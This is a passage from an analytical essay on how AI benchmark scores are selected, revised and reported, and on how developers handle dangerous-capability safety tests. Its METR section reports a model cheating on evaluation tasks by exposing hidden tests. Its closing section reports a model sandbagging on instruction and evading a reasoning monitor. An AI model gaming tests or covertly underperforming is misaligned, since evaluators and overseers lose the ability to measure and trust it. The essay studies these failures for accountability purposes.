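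San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds. They want their criteria to work like case law, with precedents building up over time. This leaves room for faults that nobody foresaw, but it also lets people judge a test by its result. The maker should therefore add numbers before the first model takes the test. A plan might look like this, though the right figures will vary from one benchmark to another:

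| What happens | What the maker has promised to do |
|---|---|
| A random check finds faults in more than 5% of tasks | Check every task, correct the faults and rescore every model |
| More than 20% of tasks are beyond repair | Retire the benchmark |
| Models score 10 points higher on the old tasks than on equally hard new ones | Replace the old tasks |
| The best models from three developers stay within the margin of error of one another for six months | Stop using the benchmark to compare leading models, but keep it for weaker ones |
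| Users no longer care about the task | Announce retirement a year ahead, and report all scores until then |

The second rule counts only tasks beyond repair because a benchmark with a high error rate can still be repairable. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems, but Epoch AI had to remove only 12 of the 350. The last rule requires a year's notice because relevance is the easiest criterion to manipulate. A benchmark maker that has to announce retirement a year ahead can't know which company's model will be doing badly when the date arrives.

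An outside body may have to apply the rules. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that a benchmark's makers sometimes run out of money or defend their work to protect their reputation, and that AI developers have little reason to retire benchmarks on which they lead. They would let government agencies or industry panels retire a benchmark, as long as its makers can appeal to independent experts and propose a partial retirement instead. An agency can also prefer one result to another, so it needs thresholds just as a developer does.

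The plan should also cover the replacement. To illustrate their method, San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a partly fictional report that retires much of the original SWE-bench and recommends SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later replaced Verified with SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew its support for Pro because its tests had many of the same faults. Before switching, a maker or developer should audit the new benchmark with the procedure it used on the old one. It should then report scores on both for a few months, so that readers can see how the same models do on each.

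## Reporting every run, including the failures

If a developer runs a benchmark several times and publishes only the best result, the score overstates how well the model usually does. This can happen even when the benchmark has no faulty tasks and the published score is accurate. Readers can correct for it only if the developer also reports the other runs.

### What the best of ten runs is worth

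A model rarely gets the same score twice, because chance affects how it writes each answer. Suppose a model's scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If its developers run the benchmark ten times and report only the best score, that score will on average be about 73.1%, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the model's average. A slightly better model that averages 71% will usually look worse if its developers report a single run.

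| Equal runs to choose from | How far the best is above the average, in standard deviations | With a standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points |

The gain grows slowly with the number of runs, but a developer can quickly end up with many runs. One that tries five levels of reasoning effort with four prompts has 20 scores to choose from, even if it runs each combination only once.

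Choosing among benchmarks has a similar effect. Suppose two developers have equally good models and test each once on 20 benchmarks, where every score has a standard deviation of 2 points. By luck, each model will lead on about ten of them. If one developer announces only its five best comparisons, its model will lead on all five, by an average of about 3.4 points. The other developer could select its own five best and show a similar lead.

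Some settings do make a model better, and a developer should look for them. But the highest score in the search is usually partly due to luck. The developer can remove most of that luck by running the chosen setting again, preferably on new tasks, and publishing the new score.

Chance differences between scores can be mistaken for the effect of a setting. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond with various prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's wording is). The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI says the differences were not statistically significant and that scores vary about as much when the settings stay the same. With so few questions, that much variation is expected, since the standard error of a score near 77% is about 3 points. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken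 and the industry keeps using them anyway* attributed the same range to different configurations and left out Epoch AI's caveat. Whatever caused the 80%, a developer who had all these scores could still choose to publish that one.

The harness matters much more. Epoch AI found that changing it moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

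Developers can also choose among versions of the model itself. The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

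In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find models that developers were testing privately, they also collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, or 43 including Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had ten, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Developers didn't have to publish these variants' scores, so they could test many and release the one that did best.

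To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. That is correct, but a developer can still publish the higher score. The margins were about 20 points either way, so the standard error was about 10. The higher of two identical copies' scores would therefore exceed the model's true score by about 6 points on average, and the highest of 27 would exceed it by about 20.

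LMArena has a stronger argument about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena says the larger figure depends on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that the gain shrinks after release as new votes arrive. If half of a model's votes date from before the developer chose it and half from after, about half of the gain from luck will remain.

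Fresh votes correct only for luck, so if the 27 variants really differ, the winner will keep its lead. LMArena sees this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the variant that Arena's visitors prefer may not be better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

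The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favours a few large companies. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Cohere employs many of the paper's authors and competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses, while LMArena was defending its own product.

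Nobody outside Meta and LMArena saw the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so the study does not show how much Meta gained or whether it chose the highest-scoring variant. Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every score permanently and allow each developer perhaps three private variants at a time. For developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena instead planned to mark a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Readers would still not see the losing variants' scores, and a developer that tested ten would avoid the label.

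### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its press release highlighted an Arena score of 1,417 for the Maverick version, which put Maverick second on the leaderboard. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then found in the fine print that this score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation. The Maverick that the public could download was a different version.

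LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests for inspection and promised to add the public version to the leaderboard, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The public version came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Luck probably explains little of this drop, because the two versions were different models.

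Meta denied that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions, and a spokeswoman said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". According to The Decoder, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

A developer who reports only the best score on each benchmark, chosen from several variants of a model, can produce a table that none of the variants matches. Suppose one variant scores 80% on coding and 60% on conversation, and another scores 70% and 75%. The developer can report 80% and 75% under one name. Both scores come from real runs, but customers can't get both from either variant.

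### Two scores for o3

OpenAI's score for o3 on FrontierMath also came from a system that customers could not use. OpenAI claimed over 25% in December 2024. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that the released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025.

The gap is about four times its standard error, so luck can't explain it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, let the model compute for longer, or used an earlier set of 180 problems instead of Epoch AI's 290. The model had also changed, as it had between o3's two sets of ARC-AGI-1 scores.

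According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the company's published results included a lower bound that matched Epoch AI's 10%. But the higher score became famous. OpenAI could have prevented much of the confusion by announcing both scores, with the cost of each, and by publishing a new score when it released a different model.

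### The edits to the Astra announcement

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how readers can lose track of scores even within a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI published it shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon with changes to five measures. OpenAI told Forlini that the withdrawal was unrelated to the benchmark figures but that it couldn't disclose the reason.

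| Measure and model | First version | Changed to | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | Back to 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | Back to 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | Back to 83% |
| ExploitBench (computer security), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | OpenAI was considering a return to 5.5% |
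| Coding, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | None reported |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | None reported |
| HealthBench Professional, Anthropic's Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | None reported |

The mathematics changes helped Astra most. Its score stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from about 10 points to about 20, then fell to about 15. But Sol's higher ExploitBench score reduced Astra's lead over its predecessor, and both Anthropic models gained on the health test.

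OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, harness and run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because these details tend to change in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score.

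Noise could easily explain the changes of a point or two, but it is a weaker explanation for the drop of nearly 10 points in Fable 5.1's mathematics score, which is about four problems on a 43-problem test. The hallucination rates returned to exactly their original values, which suggests that OpenAI restored old figures instead of measuring again. Reuel and Hardy also point out that the system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test, so readers can't calculate whether a fall from 4.2% to 2% was larger than chance would produce. None of this proves that OpenAI chose numbers to flatter Astra. A short note beside each new figure could have settled the question, and Chen would like such notes to become standard.

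A disclaimer on the page also read "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". OpenAI chose the best of several reasoning settings separately for each test. More effort usually helps, but not always. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which is what ARC Prize measured at maximum effort with OpenAI's memory features. The published post apparently used the slightly better score from a lower setting. The difference is trivial here, but on a noisier test the same rule would add several points. A customer also has to choose a setting before starting work, without knowing which will be best. OpenAI could have named one setting for the whole table, or published the score and cost at each setting.

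### METR's three scorings

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had a harder problem with GPT-5.6 Sol and handled it more openly (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

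METR could have chosen one way of scoring these attempts and published one number. Instead it published three:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

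Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

METR said it didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. People can still quote whichever figure suits them, 270 hours or 11.3, but readers can look up the others and see that the difference comes from the choice of scoring rule.

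### What to publish

A developer that wants readers to trust its scores should publish the following with each model:

1. Every benchmark it ran on the released model, including those on which a rival did better. Engineers' exploratory runs don't need a line each, but the developer should say how many it made on each benchmark.
2. The number of runs, their average, and the highest and lowest scores. The average should be the headline figure.
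3. The settings, including the exact model version, harness, prompts, reasoning effort and time limit, and any tasks left out. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical trouble, as Epoch AI notes. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems has solved only about 67% of 500.
4. The source of each rival's score, with a warning wherever the harness or settings differ.
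5. The number of model variants it tested and how it chose among them.
6. Any benchmark that it highlighted for its previous model and has now dropped, with the reason. "Every leading model scores above 95%" is a reason that readers can check.
7. A dated log of changes to the published scores, with the old number, the new one and what went wrong.

The first and sixth items would help outsiders determine whether developers leave out tests because their models did badly on them, which Baack and colleagues could not establish from announcements alone.

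Epoch AI's old FrontierMath page shows what a change log can look like. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text, because they were increasingly running out, and reran several recent models. In January 2026, it found problems with two tasks. It regraded stored answers to one, then corrected the wording of the other and reran it on every model that had scored over 10%. The page also reports trouble with particular runs. For example, Epoch AI marked ten of 290 problems wrong for Google's Gemini 3 Pro because the connection kept failing.

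### Fixed suites, standards and outside testers

Developers could follow this list voluntarily, but readers have other ways to limit the effect of selective reporting. One is a fixed suite, in which an outside company runs the same tests on every model. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) compared 14 benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis with 148 whose scores came from developers. Artificial Analysis had scores for 64.2% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark, while the developers' reports covered only 10.3%. Developers reported more scores for each model configuration, about 15 compared with about 9 from Artificial Analysis, but spread them over so many tests that models were hard to compare.

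The scattered scores were still useful. Lin and Lin used one set of benchmarks to predict how models would rank on others, and the predictions improved slightly when they used all the available developer-reported scores instead of only those from a ten-benchmark suite. In their stricter comparison, the correlation with the true rankings rose from 0.804 to 0.839. So a developer does best to run a fixed set of benchmarks that every developer shares, plus any others it likes. The suite's owner can still change its mix of benchmarks, as Artificial Analysis did in the week of Astra's launch.

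Reporting standards let developers choose their tests but specify what they must disclose. Examples are STREAM (ChemBio) (2025), for chemical and biological risk tests, and the checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026). These standards make omissions easy to spot, but there is little evidence yet that they change what developers report. The COMPare project's findings about medical trials suggest that someone has to enforce such standards.

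Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight companies' models with its own measurements and found no significant difference for any of them. One published score came from a third party and seven came from the developers. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average gap across the seven was only about 1.1 points, which could be chance. Even Llama 4 Maverick scored 67% in Epoch AI's test, close to the 69.8% Meta reported. So developers do not seem to be inventing their GPQA scores, which fits Chan's view that specific claims about scores are usually correct.

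However, Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so only a gap of about 4 to 6 points or more would have counted as significant. A developer that published the best of ten runs would probably have gone undetected. The comparison also covered only one benchmark and one model per company, and it could not show which scores developers chose to leave out.

Outside testers also make mistakes, especially with models that several companies host. When Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, the model scored around 80% with some and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch AI deliberately counted as wrong in this experiment. A developer whose own score is much higher than an outsider's may therefore be right. To let others look for such faults, Epoch AI publishes the prompt, answer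 and score for each question on some of its benchmarks. It also publishes code that closely matches what it runs.

The evaluators also depend on the companies they test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and xAI paid Epoch AI to test its Grok 4 model. Epoch AI promises to publish all results, and it has published unwelcome ones, including the 10% for o3 and 2% for Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest problems. METR had less freedom because its agreement with OpenAI required OpenAI to approve the report on Sol. METR understood this approval to be a check for confidential information and says the process changed no conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

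### Cost, secrecy and unread tables

Most of the list concerns runs that the developer has already paid for, so withholding their results saves no money. Developers might still object that repeated runs are expensive, which is true of the largest tests. Even Epoch AI saved money in its hosting experiment by using four runs per model instead of the usual 8 to 32. A developer that could afford only one run can say so and give the margin of error.

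Secrecy is a better reason for leaving something out. Rivals could learn what a company is working on from the scores of its unreleased variants, and publishing answers to hidden questions would spoil the test. A developer can still publish the number of variants and the spread of their scores without describing the variants, and release the details later. It could also show everything to an outside evaluator, if the contract lets the evaluator say publicly whether anything is missing.

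Long tables are worth publishing even if few people read them, because those few can inform many others. Researchers working through Meta's documentation found the note about the experimental version of Llama 4, and Forlini found the changes to OpenAI's post by comparing archived copies. OpenAI could have saved her that work by publishing a change log. But even Simon Willison, an independent researcher who follows new models closely, told The Verge that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print about Llama 4. Most customers will read less than he does, so the average score and the main losses belong in the headline table.

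## Safety tests in which a low score is the welcome one

Developers also test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. They hope for low scores on these tests, because a high score can oblige them to add expensive safeguards or delay a release.

When a high score on a safety test would require extra safeguards, the developer has an incentive to accept a low score without checking it and to dismiss a high one as uninformative. Suppose a developer has promised such safeguards for any model that solves 30% of the tasks on a hacking test. Its new model could solve 40%, but a fault in the harness cuts off half of the successful attempts, so it scores 20%. If the same fault lowered a score on a coding benchmark, the engineers would read the logs and repair the harness. Here they have little reason to look for the fault,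 because the low score lets them avoid a delay. If the model had scored 40%, they could have objected that the answers were on the web, or that solving exercises is not the same as attacking a bank.

### Safety frameworks as advance commitments

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which work much like a pre-registered plan. A framework names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, and states what the developer will do once a model reaches that threshold. The system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra give these examples:

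| Capability and level | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| AI research (Anthropic's "AI R&D-4") | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | A set standard of security, and a written case that the company has reduced the risk from a model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level |
| Biology and chemistry (OpenAI's "High") | The model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Safeguards such as refusals, blocks and bans |
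| Cybersecurity (OpenAI's "Critical") | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction | Safeguards even for use inside the company |

No test measures these thresholds directly, so a developer has to choose easier tests as stand-ins and decide what score on each would be a warning. It can therefore weaken the commitment without changing the framework, by replacing a test or moving its warning score. Some of these changes are improvements, such as replacing a test that turned out to be faulty. If the developer reports enough detail, a reader can begin by checking whether the model would have triggered a warning under the old test and score.

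Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports a change to a warning threshold. In the test, experts with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus with the model's help, and graders counted the protocol's critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had registered an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. It then lowered the threshold to 1.8, explaining that this better represented the obstacles people would face in carrying out such a protocol. Fewer failures mean more dangerous help, so the change lets future models improve further before they trigger the warning.

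Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is outside both thresholds, so the change didn't affect this verdict. The change could matter for a later model, because the group using the previous model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 appeared less helpful than Opus 4.5, but its users had three days for the task and the earlier group had four. Anthropic discloses this and says it may explain some of the difference. A team hoping for a high score would probably have wanted to repeat the trial with the extra day.

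### Sixteen members of staff

Opus 4.6 also passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic had used to show that its models were below the AI R&D-4 threshold. In one test, the model had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic had set the cutoff at a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with an experimental harness. Anthropic concluded that the automated tests were no longer useful for showing that a model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold and said it would probably stop using them. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

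Anthropic had a respectable reason for discounting the passed tests. They were short tasks that any replacement for a researcher would have to manage, so passing them was necessary for having the ability but didn't prove it. A pass should still raise the probability that the model has the ability. Anthropic accepted this, calling its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and predicting that models would probably cross the threshold soon. It also prepared the report on sabotage risk that the threshold would have required, and the required security was already in place, so declaring the threshold crossed would have changed little in practice.

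METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey was weaker evidence than "none of 16" suggests. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have got the same result, even though a 40% chance would be alarming.

Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly gave the lower answer, so the accurate count was 15 of 16. METR saw only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard. However, Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also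 have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold, and a fair check would have included them.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, and the questions in its main table were about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for a chance below 1%.

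METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of such automation. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also thought Anthropic was right to release the model. He thought its system for deciding had broken down, though he considered every other developer's system worse. In a second post, he doubted that the process would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

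### The rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic changed the promised response as well. A rewritten version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026, the same month as the Opus 4.6 system card. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

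The argument for this condition is that a pause by one company does little for safety if its rivals carry on and overtake it. An unconditional promise that the company would break under pressure might also be worse than a weaker one that it would keep. The news site Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The old pledge depended on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough. The new one also depends on the size of its lead, which outsiders can't easily check. A company would also be most tempted to go ahead without safeguards in a close race.

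Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 with the safeguards it judged necessary, so it did not need the rewrite to avoid pausing that model. But it made the change just after saying that its next models might well cross a threshold, when the old promise was becoming more likely to constrain it.

The new policy relies more on published risk reports, in which Anthropic argues for its estimate of the danger. Outside reviewers can criticise these arguments, as METR did with the staff survey. METR pointed out that one employee had never given the answer attributed to the whole group, and it then expected Anthropic to correct the report. However, METR disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic remove only sensitive information.

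### The biology tests that OpenAI replaced

OpenAI changed its biology tests when it released Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's Critical level in biology covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI kept one of the three biological design tests it had used for this level, retired the other two and added three new ones. The table shows the best score OpenAI reports for any version of Astra it tested.

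| What the model has to do | Status | Astra | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how well altered virus shells will package | Kept | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predict how changes to a human protein affect its function | New | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predict which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | New | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | New | 12.58 | 9.40 |
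| Identify which designed protein binds to its target | Retired | 0.0% | 30% |
| Design DNA that binds to certain proteins | Retired | 11.27% | 90% |

Astra was on the safe side of the threshold on all six tests, so OpenAI did not avoid the Critical level by dropping a test. It also gave specific reasons for dropping the protein-binding and DNA tests. In the protein-binding test, some unfinished versions of the model had worked out that each set contained only one right answer from a setting whose name included "single_true". The DNA test compared designs with another program's predictions instead of laboratory measurements, so a model could score well by copying that program's mistakes. OpenAI says it was working on replacements before it began testing Astra, and it published scores from the old tests one last time.

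A critic could still question the new thresholds. OpenAI calls them preliminary, admits they were difficult to set, and says it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It does not say whether it chose them before seeing Astra's scores. OpenAI could have removed this doubt about timing by publishing the thresholds before the test.

The 0.0% on protein binding also needs an explanation. Each set had five candidates, so a model picking at random would find the right one about a fifth of the time. Astra was not told how many were right, which makes the task harder, but its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%. The clue in the setting's name could only have raised the score. Anthropic advises suspecting a broken task when a strong model always fails, and that applies here even though zero was the reassuring result. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra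 was among the first models to generate workable protein designs within the limits of another task.

The tests for the lower level, High, could cause more trouble in future. Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI treats it as High, but OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may be saturated. If it retires them, a later model with the same abilities would pass one of the two remaining tests. Passes on a saturated hazard test are still evidence of danger, so OpenAI should keep counting them until a better test provides evidence to the contrary.

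### A decision against convenience

In cybersecurity, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level, although it had several possible excuses not to. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different published one. The company therefore built a new test set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

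OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a web browser without their help. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. This was a sound objection, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets in its own tests. OpenAI could have emphasised that finding, since its definition of Critical refers to hardened systems, but it based its judgement on the stronger evidence.

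Because of the designation, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter rules and now pays for extra computing to monitor the model's use. But it released Astra on the day it published the system card, and a reputation for unmatched hacking skill may attract some customers. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will accept an unwelcome score that costs it money, but weaker evidence that it would accept one that stopped a launch.

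### A biology trial that both sides can quote

Most biology tests measure how well a model answers questions, while the frameworks cover what people could do with its help. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 could use the internet but not AI. The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four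 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded.

So few people succeeded that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result. By the standard formula, raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

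They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a post-hoc analysis, and estimated that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

Active Site, which ran the trial, gives a fair reading of the results in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* It concludes that AI probably did not have a large effect, and that a more precise estimate would need a larger sample. Other accurate summaries could mislead. A developer could offer reassurance by announcing that novices with AI did slightly worse than those without it, although the difference was one person. A campaigner could announce that AI raised novices' chance of success by 42%, leaving out that the analysis was post-hoc and that its interval includes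 the possibility of no effect.

The trial also can't show whether the models were weak or the novices used them badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues think question-and-answer benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps untrained people, while their trial may understate what more skilled users could achieve. They warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, especially since newer models have come out.

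Their procedure was better than most. The people assessing the results did not know who had used AI. The team lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but did so before learning which group each participant was in, and reported the change. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, but the team says they had no authority over the design.

Forecasters have also said in advance what a future result would mean to them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Anyone who later calls a fivefold result unimportant will have to explain why these forecasters were wrong.

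### Adapting the safeguards

Pre-registration, change logs and blind audits work the same way whichever score is welcome. But some choices that prevent exaggeration on an ordinary benchmark would hide danger on a safety test:

| Choice | Ordinary benchmark | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score from several runs | The average | The highest, with the average beside it |
| Harness | The same standard one for every model | The strongest one the testers can build |
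| Refusals to answer | Count as failures | Count as successes, or test a version trained not to refuse |
| Scores to check first | High ones, for leaked answers and lenient grading | Low ones, for weak testing effort |
| Result too uncertain to call | Does not support a claim of ability | Does not support a claim of safety |

Both companies already do some of this. Anthropic tests several versions of a model from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and bases its assessment on the highest scores. Its experimental harness more than doubled Opus 4.6's result on the code-speed test, which shows that a score from an ordinary harness can be far below what a model can achieve.

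How a developer counts refusals can by itself determine whether a model scores above or below a safety threshold. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold that OpenAI took from experts' answers. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, the score rose to 90%. The two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. Leaving those 16 out, as METR did with cheating in one of its three scorings of GPT-5.6 Sol, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI used the 90% score, though a developer looking for reassurance could have published only the 63%.

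Testers can check whether they are testing a model thoroughly enough by including harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones. If the model fails harmless tasks it is known to be able to do, the harness or the prompts are probably at fault, and its low score on the dangerous tasks is weak evidence that it can't do them. The developer should also state beforehand how much time and computing power the testers will have, so that it can't stop them as soon as they get a low score.

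This check would not catch a model that did the harmless tasks properly but deliberately failed the dangerous ones, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. Astra was following instructions, so these tests do not show that it would sandbag on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.
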